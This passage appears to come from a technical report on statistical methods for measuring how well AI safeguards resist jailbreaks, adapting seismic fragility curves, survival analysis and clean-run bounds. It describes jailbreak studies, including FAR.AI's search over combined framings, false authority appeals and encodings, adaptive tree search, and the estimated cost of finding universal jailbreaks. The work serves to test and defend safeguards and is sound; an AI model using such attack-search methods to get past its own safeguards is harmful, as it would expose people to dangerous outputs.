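This is the same as Φ(ln(x/A)/b), where A is the median capacity and b the dispersion, if v = 1/b and u = −(ln A)/b. A tester who has estimated the intercept u and the slope v can therefore calculate

A = exp(−u/v) and b = 1/v

Baker (2015), in *Efficient analytical fragility function fitting using dynamic structural analysis*, recommends estimating the curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. If the curve gives a failure probability of p at some budget, the probability of exactly z failures among n requests is binomial:

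C(n, z) × p^z × (1 − p)^(n−z)

The four failures observed at $10 have a 21% chance of occurring if the curve gives a failure probability of 10% at that budget, and a 5% chance if it gives 20%. Multiplying these probabilities over the five budgets gives the likelihood of the whole dataset, and a computer varies u and v to maximize the logarithm of this likelihood. This is called probit regression in statistical software, and Baker's *Fragility function fitting* provides Excel and Matlab files for it. The method also works if every request has its own budget, so that n is always 1. Mai and colleagues write the likelihood this way for earthquakes of different strengths.

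For the invented data, the best values are u = −2.69 and v = 0.62, which give a median capacity of about $77 and a dispersion of about 1.6. Setting u + v ln x equal to −1.645 gives a budget of about $5.40, at which 5% of requests fail.

Standard software also reports the variances of u and v and their covariance. A linear approximation known as the delta method converts them into an error for the median:

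Var(ln A) ≈ [Var(u) + 2(ln A) Cov(u, v) + (ln A)² Var(v)]/v²

Here the standard error of ln A is 0.25, so the 95% interval for the median runs from about $47 to $126. The same method applied to the logarithm of the 5% failure point gives an interval of about $2.80 to $10.60. The dispersion could be from about 1.2 to 2.4. These intervals cover only the error from having few tests, which is one part of bU, the uncertainty about the median.

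A simpler approach is least squares, which chooses the curve with the smallest squared differences between observed and predicted rates. It treats differences of the same size as equally serious, even though observed rates vary less by chance near 0% and 100% than near 50%. Baker compares a curve that predicts a 10% failure rate where no failures occurred with one that predicts 60% where the safeguard failed in half the tests. Both are wrong by 10 percentage points. With 40 tests, though, a true rate of 10% would produce no failures only 1.5% of the time, while a true rate of 60% would produce exactly 20 failures 5.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a true rate of 50%.

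In Baker's example, least squares gave higher collapse probabilities under weak shaking than the data supported. In the invented dataset, least squares moves the 5% failure point from $5.40 to about $4.80, a small change compared with the width of the interval. The difference would matter more if the results fit the curve less closely.

### Budgets below the tested range

Some engineers fit a logit curve instead, which assumes that log capacity follows a logistic distribution:

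P(failure | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u + v ln x)))

The best values for the invented data are now u = −4.77 and v = 1.10. The median is still exp(−u/v), or about $76, and the 5% failure point is about $5.20. The slope has a different scale, so the dispersion is π/(v√3), or about 1.65. The median, 5% failure point and dispersion are all close to those from the probit fit.

The data are only 1.4 times as probable under the probit curve as under the logit curve, which is too small a difference to justify preferring either. At $0.10, however, the probit curve gives about one failure in 52,000 requests and the logit curve about one in 1,500. A developer worried about very cheap attacks would need thousands of tests at $0.10 if either rate is right. Without such tests, the tester should report both curves or give no estimates below $1.

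### Attacks recorded until they succeed

A pass or fail result does not record how much the attacker had spent when the safeguard failed. Testers can measure this by letting each attack run until it succeeds. The cost at that point is the capacity for that request. When every attack succeeds, ln A is the average of the log capacities and b is their standard deviation. But testers usually have to stop at some spending limit, such as $100. An attack that has not succeeded by then is a censored observation, which shows only that the capacity exceeds $100.

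Dropping the censored observations makes a safeguard look weaker than it is. On the fitted probit curve, about 56% of requests fail by $100, and the median capacity among those requests alone is about $30 instead of $77. Maximum likelihood avoids this error by using both kinds of observation. A success at cost x contributes the probability density at x, and an unsuccessful attack contributes the probability of surviving to $100:

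- success at x: φ(ln(x/A)/b)/b
- no success by $100: 1 − Φ(ln(100/A)/b)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Baker uses the same approach for simulated buildings that are still standing at the strongest shaking tested.

In Baker's simulations, pass or fail tests at a few fixed levels of shaking mostly worked better than strengthening each earthquake until the building collapsed. Strengthening 20 earthquakes this way took 227 analyses on average and gave a 9% error in the median. Testing 45 earthquakes at each of three levels took 135 analyses and gave a 6% error, although the estimate of the dispersion was slightly worse.

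This comparison may not apply to red-teaming. An engineer has to run a new analysis for each increase in shaking, but an attacker who has spent $100 has already spent $1, $3, $10 and $30. If attacks stop when they succeed, the 200 invented tests would cost about $4,100. For the same money, the tester could attack about 64 requests, stopping each attack when it succeeds or reaches $100, and record the cost of each success. On the fitted curve, this would give about the same precision with a third as many requests. The standard error would be 0.23 instead of 0.25 for the log median, and about 0.34 either way for the log of the 5% failure point.

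The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the curve without assuming a lognormal shape. At each level of effort where a failure occurs, the tester divides the number of failures d by the number of requests n still under attack. The estimated share of requests that survive beyond effort t is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all failures up to t

and the failure curve is 1 − S(t). Suppose a tester attacks ten requests and two succeed on the first attempt. Nothing succeeds on the second attempt, after which the developer bans three of the accounts and ends those tests. One of the remaining five requests succeeds on the third attempt. The estimated share surviving is 8/10 × 4/5, or 64%. Counting the three interrupted requests as survivors would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 57%.

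The estimate is reliable only if the interruptions are unrelated to the chance of success. If the developer bans the accounts with the most promising attacks, the requests that stay in the test are harder than those that leave, and the 64% is too high. Stopping every attack at the same limit avoids this problem.

A Kaplan–Meier curve also ends at the last test, so the median capacity is unknown if fewer than half the requests have failed by then. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of computer security rules, faced the same problem. It followed 1,584 exceptions that programmers had added to detection rules to stop false alarms. Programmers had removed 203 of them by the end of the study, and the survival curve never fell to one half. The study therefore reports survival at fixed times and the restricted mean, which is the average survival time within the first three years and equals the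 area under the survival curve up to that limit.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies similar measures to AI agents, but measures time as the number of attack strategies tried before the first success. A survival curve over strategies depends on their order, because trying the best strategy first instead of last makes the same agent look much weaker.

### A survival study of repeated jailbreaks

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applied the Kaplan–Meier method to three small open models: Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The test used 60 requests from HarmBench, 20 each from the categories of misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Topol sent each request word for word up to ten times, stopping at the first success.

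A larger language model rated each response on a five-level scale. Responses in the top two levels counted as jailbreaks, including those that refused the final goal but gave specific steps towards it. On 749 human-labelled examples, the model's ratings matched the labels in 76.5% of cases, conflicted with them in 17.1% and were intermediate in the rest.

| Model | Surviving five attempts | Surviving ten attempts |
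|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97% | 93% |

Since Topol stopped every unsuccessful series at ten attempts, these values are just the shares of requests for which no attempt had yet succeeded. The Kaplan–Meier formula would give different values only if some series had ended before the tenth attempt without a success.

Topol compared the curves with the log-rank test, which checks the number of failures at each attempt against the number expected if two models had the same curve. Phi-3 Mini was clearly weaker than both Llama and Qwen (p < 0.0001). The difference between Llama and Qwen could easily be chance (p = 0.48). Within general harm, the difference between those two models was significant (p = 0.037), but this was one of nine comparisons within categories. With nine independent tests, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 is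 37% even if no real differences exist.

Topol's table also lists a "median time-to-jailbreak" of 2 attempts for Llama and 6 for Qwen. Neither can be a median over all requests, because at least 90% of requests survived all ten attempts. The table lists 2 for Phi-3 Mini, but more than half of the requests survived five attempts, so the true median is between 6 and 10. These numbers are apparently medians over the successful attacks only, which mistakenly drops the censored observations.

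The study also reports hazards. The hazard at an attempt is the share of the surviving requests that fail on it:

h(t) = [S(t−1) − S(t)]/S(t−1)

For Phi-3 Mini, the hazard averaged about 11% per attempt over the first five attempts and 3% over the next five. Topol describes the early attempts as a period when the model's protections weaken, and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during that period. But the study describes its attacks as single-turn. If each attempt started a new conversation, the model could not have weakened from one attempt to the next. As in the Beta model, the hazard can drop simply because the safeguard fails on the easy requests first.

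### Differences between requests and attack families

A random-effects model allows for the difficulty that repeated attacks on one request have in common. It adds a difficulty term for each request and, if needed, one for each attack family:

P(failure) = Φ(u + v ln x + r + f)

Here r is the term for the request and f is the term for the family. The tester assumes that the values of r follow a bell curve with mean zero and estimates the variance of that curve, along with u and v, rather than estimating each r separately. The tester treats f the same way.

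This model has two failure curves. Setting r and f to zero gives the curve for the median request under a median family. Averaging over all their values gives the probability for a randomly chosen request and family:

average P(failure | x) = Φ((u + v ln x)/√(1 + σ²))

where σ² is the variance of r + f. The two curves cross at 50%, and the average curve is flatter.

The invented dataset illustrates the difference if we ignore attack families. Suppose the median request has a capacity of $77, repeated attacks on any one request have a dispersion of 0.8, and the log capacities of different requests have a standard deviation of 1.4. The total dispersion is √(0.8² + 1.4²), or about 1.6, as in the probit fit. A budget of $5.40 then gives a 5% chance of failure on a random request but only a 0.05% chance on the median request, because nearly all the failures at that budget come from unusually easy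 requests. A developer who reports the curve for the median request would understate the risk from attacks at that budget about a hundredfold.

A random effect for families is a compromise between pooling all attacks and fitting a separate curve to each family. The model pulls each family's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for families with few tests. Suppose the overall median is $80 and tests of one family alone give $20, with a standard error of 0.5 on the log scale. If the true log medians of families also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the two values get equal weight and the combined estimate is $40. With only three or four families, the tester can hardly estimate how much families vary, so separate curves are safer. The model also treats the families as a random sample, whereas an attacker will look for the best one.

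No study of safeguards appears to have fitted such a model in full, but *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) fitted one to a harmless task. The language model GPT-4o mini had to copy a meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. The number of rules stands in for the attacker's effort, and a wrong replacement for a safeguard failure. A program checked every replacement, so there was no judge error. The paper fitted a logit model, with a random difficulty for each request, to 642,430 replacements across 2,958 requests.

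Kutomanov defines capacity as the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements, averaged over all requests, falls to a chosen level. At 95%, capacity was about 37 or 38 rules. The calculation is the same as solving for the 5% failure point in dollars, and the delta method also gives its error.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, extends the work to seven models and gives an approximate formula for the average of a logit model. If L is the logit for the median request and σ² the variance of difficulty, then

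average probability of success ≈ 1/(1 + exp(−L/√(1 + 3σ²/π²)))

For GPT-4o mini's ability to keep its place in the text, the estimated variance was about 12.4. With that variance, an average success rate of 95% requires a success rate of about 99.8% on the median request. When the average is 50%, the success rate on the median request is also 50%, whatever the variance.

Requests varied less in difficulty as the number of rules grew, probably because a long list averages out easy and hard rules. Assuming a constant variance therefore distorted the fitted curves. Even with a changing variance, capacities at the 95% level were unstable. One was 5,071 words or 1.9 words, depending on the number of rules at which Kutomanov evaluated the variance. For this reason, the later paper reports capacities only at the 50% level.

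Safeguard testers can't avoid the problem in the same way, because they usually care most about low failure probabilities. But they can check the model against the raw results for the median request, as Kutomanov did. Because of this check, Kutomanov went back to constant variance for 8 of the 21 quantities studied.

### Results that break the fit

Maximum likelihood estimation can fail completely when there are few tests. *Robust a posteriori estimation of probit-lognormal seismic fragility curves* (Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues, 2025) identifies three kinds of dataset that cause this: no test ends in failure, every test ends in failure, or all the failures occur at higher intensities than all the passes. With no failures, a tester can put an upper limit on the failure probability but can't fit a curve.

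The case without overlap is easier to miss. Suppose a tester runs four attacks at each of the five budgets, and the safeguard withstands every attack at $10 or less and none at $30 or more. A step anywhere between $10 and $30 would predict these results with certainty, so the best-fitting curve has zero dispersion and its median could be any value in that range. The tester would conclude from only 12 passes that a $9 attack never succeeds.

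Van Biesbroeck and colleagues note that a good intensity measure makes this more common, because passes and failures overlap less when the dispersion is small. Kutomanov had a similar problem when all the replacements in a range of loads were correct. The likelihood kept rising as the estimated effect of that range grew without limit, so Kutomanov left such ranges out. For a curve with only two parameters, Baker found that a level without failures still constrains it well if at least two other levels have some failures.

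One fix is to combine the likelihood with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of A and b is before the tests. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues start from a standard prior that assumes as little as possible and multiply it by a power of the dispersion so that extreme dispersions no longer dominate the result. Powers from 0.1 to 1.9 gave nearly the same results. Their prior makes step-shaped curves less likely but doesn't rule them out. Ruling them out would require a prior that excludes very small dispersions, which would be wrong for a structure whose true dispersion is small.

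Penalised likelihood is a simpler version of the same idea. The tester subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood for implausible values and reports the single best curve. For the 20 attacks without overlap, suppose the penalty is

(ln b − ln 1.6)²/(2 × 0.5²)

which corresponds to a bell-curve prior for ln b centred on ln 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best dispersion is then about 0.8 instead of zero, the median is about $17 and the 5% failure point about $5. Centring the penalty on a dispersion of 0.4 instead gives a dispersion of 0.3 and a 5% failure point of about $11. The results of the 20 attacks are the same in both cases, so a tester who uses a prior should show how much the answer depends on it.

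When the same request is tested repeatedly, the fit still works but its intervals are too narrow. Suppose a tester attacks 40 requests ten times each at one budget, and the results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average failure rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, times what it would be for 400 independent tests. The 400 tests give about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.3 times the one from a simple probit fit.

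The size of this effect varies. Kutomanov cites a study by Miller in which correct standard errors for ordinary language-model benchmarks were up to about three times the naive ones. In a study by Messing, ignoring differences between tasks and prompts had a milder effect. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91% to 93% of the time.

A random-effects model corrects the intervals if its assumptions hold, but a clustered bootstrap needs fewer assumptions. The tester draws requests at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original list, keeps all the tests of each chosen request together, and fits the curve again. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Kutomanov used 200 such resamples to get standard errors for the check on median requests.

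The clustered bootstrap does not work well with only a handful of attack families. Four families can produce only 35 different resamples, all drawn from those same four families. The bootstrap also fails when many resamples have no overlap between passes and failures, as often happens in small datasets. Each of those resamples gives a step-shaped curve, so the tester needs a prior or a penalty inside the bootstrap as well.

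### Choosing the next test

The best levels to test depend on what the tester wants to estimate. Baker simulated 1,000 datasets for each of many test plans, with 40 tests at each of three levels, and recorded how much the estimates varied. The estimate of the median was most precise when the failure probabilities at the lowest and highest levels were about 20% and 70%. For the dispersion, the best values were 20% and 96%, because widely spaced points determine a slope better. For the yearly rate of collapse, they were about 2% and 40% to 50%, because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. If attackers with small budgets are also the most common, AI testers should concentrate on the lower half of the curve. On the invented probit curve, failure probabilities of 2% and 40% correspond to about $3 and $50.

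The same reasoning can guide the next 40 tests in the invented example. The table shows how much those tests would reduce the standard errors of the log median and the log 5% failure point if the fitted probit curve were correct.

| Budget per request | Maximum cost of 40 tests | Reduction for the median | Reduction for the 5% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $40 | 1% | 7% |
| $5 | $200 | under 1% | 15% |
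| $10 | $400 | under 1% | 14% |
| $30 | $1,200 | 8% | 4% |
| $100 | $4,000 | 24% | 1% |
| $250 | $10,000 | 28% | 6% |
| $1,000 | $40,000 | 24% | 11% |

Tests at about $5 improve the estimate of the lower tail most. For the median, tests at $250 are best because none of the first 200 tests went above $100, but tests at $100 are nearly as informative for less than half the money. Engineers seldom face this trade-off between information and cost, since simulating strong shaking costs about as much as simulating weak shaking.

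Tests at $1,000 would also make the estimate of the 5% failure point more precise, even though that point is far below $1,000. They would help estimate the slope of the whole curve, so the improvement is real only if the same lognormal curve holds from $5 to $1,000. A tester who doubts that would do better to test near the budgets of interest.

All these choices depend on a curve that the tester doesn't know yet. Baker suggests starting with a rough guess, updating it after each batch, and spreading the tests over more intensities when the guess is poor. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues automate this with an algorithm that chooses each test based on the results so far. For every possible intensity, it calculates how much a pass or a failure would change the estimated curve and weights the two changes by their current probabilities. It then tests at the intensity with the largest expected change.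 The intensities it chooses tend to fall into two groups, one on each side of the median.

They tried this on a computer model of pipework from a French nuclear reactor, using 80,000 simulated earthquakes to establish the true curve. Earthquakes picked at random were mostly too weak to cause failure. With 20 of them, the estimated curve was often close to a vertical step, and its 95% interval was narrow and wrong. With 20 tests chosen by the algorithm, the intervals followed the true curve, and with 80 they followed it closely. A red team that mostly tries low-effort attacks also risks getting a narrow interval that is wrong.

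Van Biesbroeck and colleagues suggest stopping when one more test changes the estimated curve by less than about 5%, provided that passes and failures overlap. In their main example, tests beyond about the first 100 narrowed the interval around the estimated curve but barely reduced its slight remaining bias, because the true curve was not exactly lognormal.

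## What few or no observed failures can show

A red team that attacks a well-protected model may see no failures and so have no curve to fit. The team can still work out how high the probability of failure might be. The answer depends on how many tests it ran, how it chose the attacks and, for predictions about future attacks, what it assumed before testing.

### The upper bound after a clean run

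Suppose that the safeguard fails on each test independently with probability p. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of n tests would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability p is 2.95%, and after 1,000 it is 0.299%. Statisticians often approximate this bound by the rule of three, 3/n, where n is the number of tests. The rule works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 1,000 tests it gives 0.3%, but for 10 tests it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%.

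The 95% means that if the true p were above the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of lying below the bound. Calculating that probability requires assuming how probable each value of p was before the tests.

The same reasoning works with a few failures. The tester finds the value of p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. For large n, this is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. One failure in 1,000 tests raises the upper bound from 0.30% to 0.47%. The corresponding lower bound is about 0.005%, so a single failure proves that the safeguard can fail but leaves its failure rate uncertain by a factor of about 90. If the developer then repairs the weakness, the other 999 tests can't be counted as successes for the new version, because the repair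 may have changed how it handles them.

As with attack success rates, a bound for prompts differs from a bound for responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Four of 328 prompts produced a response that the judge rated more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of them were harmful, so the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

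### The next n attacks

A run of n tests without a failure gives little assurance about the next n attacks, however large n is. At the 95% upper confidence bound on p, the chance that a single attack succeeds, (1 − p)^n is 5%, so the chance of at least one failure in the next n attacks is 95%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, for example, a tester can't exclude, at 95% confidence, a 95% chance that the safeguard will fail at least once in the next 1,000 attacks.

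A stronger claim is that the next m attacks together have at most a 5% chance of producing any failure. To make it with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 58 failure-free tests per future attack, because ln 0.05/ln 0.95 is about 58.4. For 1,000 future attacks, that means about 58,400 tests.

These figures are pessimistic because they use the highest value of p that fits the data. A Bayesian analysis averages over all values of p instead, weighted by a prior and by how well each value explains the clean run. If the prior is a Beta(α, β) distribution, the chance that the next m tests are also clean is approximately

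(n/(n + m))^α

For m = n this is 2^(−α), so the answer depends almost entirely on α, which the tester chose before running any tests. The uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable, has α = 1 and gives a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next n tests. Jeffreys' prior has α = 1/2 and gives 29%. Statisticians use it because its results don't depend on whether they work with p or a transformation of it, such as its logit. It also puts more weight on very low rates, giving a rate below 0.1% a prior probability of 2%, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior.

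A developer might also think the safeguard could be perfect. Suppose the prior gives a 50% probability to p = 0 and spreads the other 50% uniformly. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the safeguard is imperfect falls to 1 in 1,002. The table shows the chance of at least one failure in future attacks after those tests.

| Assumption | Next 100 | Next 1,000 | Next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
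| p at its 95% upper bound | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| Uniform prior | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 5% | 29% | 70% |
| 50% chance of a perfect safeguard | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

Every row assumes the same result of 1,000 tests with no failures. This result is strong evidence against failure rates above 0.5%, since a safeguard with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests less than 1% of the time. It hardly helps to distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.001%, because a safeguard would pass every test about 90% of the time at the first rate and 99% of the time at the second. The forecast depends on the differences between such low rates, so the prior largely determines it.

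The last prior is hard to defend for skilled human attackers. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that such attackers had succeeded against every system they tested. The prior is more plausible for a narrow family of attacks that a filter may block every time.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, published two clean runs in July 2026. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, it collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks include ways of framing a request, false appeals to authority, text encodings and fixed follow-up messages. Combining them gives more than 100 million possible attacks. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

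The testers ran all 1,500 attacks against each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so they worked in three rounds. They first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain. They counted an attack as universal if it reached the leaderboard's 75% threshold in the last round.

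| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the random attacks give an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of universal jailbreaks among all the attacks that FAR.AI's random procedure could have produced. This bound does not apply to the share of harmful requests that the models answer. An attack that worked on three of the eight requests in every domain would have dropped out in the first round and would not appear in the table.

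Even 0.3% of 100 million combinations would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The bound is also weaker for any one type of attack. FAR.AI divided the random attacks about evenly among 23 core strategies, with about 43 attacks for each. After 43 clean tests, the upper bound for a single strategy is 6.7%.

The bound doesn't apply to attacks chosen for their effectiveness. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. Against Grok 4.5, the figures were 6.3% and 77%. The expert used the same building blocks but combined the ones that had worked before. For the 500 expert attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula gives a bound of 0.6%, but this would apply only to further attacks that the same person chose in the same way.

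FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Franco's tree search, which does adapt, succeeded on about 5% of requests against the same model, Claude Fable 5. A model with no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test can still fail regularly, because succeeding on a single request is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

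The judge made the test stricter than the 75% threshold suggests. FAR.AI counted a response as harmful only if all three of its automated evaluators did. Its staff labelled 600 responses by hand and found that the evaluators had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. At those error rates, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and usually fall short of the threshold. An attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach 75% on average. Nobody knows whether the evaluators missed as many jailbreaks on the two strongest models. The hand-labelled sample included 200 responses from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a real jailbreak, so the sample can't be used to estimate a miss rate for those models.

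The comparison with the weaker models is more informative than the bound alone. If Claude Fable 5 had been as vulnerable to the random attacks as Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attack would have had a 1.8% chance of being universal. The chance of finding none in 1,000 would have been 0.982^1000, or about 1 in 80 million. The test is therefore very strong evidence that Claude Fable 5 resists this kind of attack better than Gemini 3.1 Pro does, though some attacks of this kind might still work.

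### The cost floor of $14,200

FAR.AI also estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak with its tools. The attacker tries candidates in random order, first on 8 requests and then, if at least half succeed, on enough others to make 103. That number gives an 80% chance of accepting an attack with a true success rate of 85% and at most a 5% chance of accepting one with a rate of only 75%. The expected cost is a product:

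cost = price per request × requests per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

The correction increases the effort required when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because an attacker searching at random is then more likely to miss them all.

With no successes, the number of candidates per success would be infinite. FAR.AI therefore replaces the zero with 3, as in the rule of three. Three successes in 1,000 candidates would mean searching about 333 candidates on average to find one success. FAR.AI reports the resulting cost of $14,200 as a minimum, because the true share of universal jailbreaks may be lower than 0.3% or even zero.

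FAR.AI describes this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That claim is too strong, because $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost. If 0.3% of candidates are universal, an attacker who spends a tenth of that amount, $1,420, has about a 10% chance of finding one.

The figure is also the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the random search found nothing either. It therefore doesn't describe any of these models in particular. It stays the same even if the attacker skips the first round and tries every candidate on 103 requests. By FAR.AI's formula, the first round should make the search about 13 times cheaper when almost every candidate fails it, so the floor for an attacker who uses the first round may be closer to $1,100.

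The costs for the weaker models come from two calculations. FAR.AI's headline figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The longer formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The models rank the same either way, but the size of the gap is less certain than the headline comparison of $58 with $14,200 implies. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains that the dollar figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools. They leave out the cost of building those tools, and an attacker with a better method could spend much less.

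### When a clean benchmark is strong evidence

Kaur asks how far a clean run should change a developer's mind. Suppose the developer is deciding between two hypotheses: the failure rate is p, which would be too high, or it is p/2, which would be acceptable. A clean run of n tests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, running all of them without a failure multiplies the odds by 0.073, which reduces even odds to about 1 to 14. If p is 0.1%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. The table shows how many tests without a failure the developer needs to divide the odds by 2, 10 or 100.

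| Higher failure rate, p | Divide odds by 2 | Divide odds by 10 | Divide odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 457 | 914 |
| 0.1% | 1,385 | 4,602 | 9,203 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,048 | 92,096 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,513 | 921,030 |

Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent tests. Running that many without a failure can halve the odds only if p is above about 0.0014%. For rarer failures, no feasible benchmark can provide even that much evidence, however varied its prompts. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below this limit, because nobody has measured those rates well. The mathematics is simple, as Kaur acknowledges, and much of it goes back to a 1983 medical paper on trials without adverse events.

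The eight test suites that Kaur reviewed had between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A safeguard with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass AdvBench with no failures 59% of the time. A suite would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. At a failure rate of 1%, 298 prompts are enough, and six of the eight suites have that many. Comparing two models takes more data than checking one. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a test with AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

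These numbers are valid only if the tests are independent, but benchmarks often contain several versions of the same prompt. If AdvBench consisted of groups of ten similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, the upper bound after a run with no failures would rise from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%.

Kaur also finds that a clean run is sometimes stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts, this happens when p is above about 0.13%. At a p of 1%, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale, but both results favour the lower failure rate. Testers would expect about five failures if the rate were 1% and between two and three if it were 0.5%, so a single failure is closer to the number expected at the lower rate. Even so, a failure that testers can reproduce shows that the model can produce the harmful output at all.

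A test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones can provide the same evidence with fewer trials. Suppose a red-team campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one only 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break the system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9), or nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much for a failure rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead break safe systems 85% of the time, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

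The whole campaign counts as one trial here, because an expert who chooses each of a hundred prompts after seeing the last response hasn't run a hundred independent tests. To estimate the 90%, testers also need to run the campaign against systems they know are unsafe, which Kaur says almost no developer reports doing. In FAR.AI's test, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro partly served this purpose. Their results showed that the toolkit could find universal jailbreaks where these were common, but not that it would find a rare weakness in a well-defended model.

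### Using output probabilities instead of counts

Within Kaur's framework, a passive benchmark can detect a rare failure only if its measurement becomes more sensitive. One way to do this is to look at the probabilities of the model's possible responses, because a refusal looks the same whether the model had a 1% chance of answering the request or a one-in-a-billion chance.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then usually draws one at random. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a response gives the probability of the complete response. Anyone with access to these probabilities can therefore calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

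*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes early work by Wu and Hilton (2024), who estimated how often a model would produce one particular token when it always chose the most probable token. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution, so their estimates apply only to that distribution. If real users or attackers write different prompts, a token that is extremely rare in the experiment may be common in practice.

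### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict more general kinds of harmful behaviour, using far fewer queries than a model receives after release. SABER extrapolates from a few attempts on each request to many, while their method extrapolates from a few different queries to many. It has six steps:

1. Draw m queries from the same source as the queries expected after release.
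2. For each query, find p, the probability that the model's response will be harmful. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.
3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A p of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a p of 50% has a score of 0.37.
4. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each, note the share of all queries that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the second and so on.
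5. Fit a straight line through these ten points: ln(share) = aψ + b.
6. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this score back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

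Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, the fitted line gives a p of one in a million for the riskiest 1% of queries and one in 10,000 for the riskiest 0.1%. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Because the line is straight, −ln p falls by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries | −ln p | Forecast p for the riskiest query |
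|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
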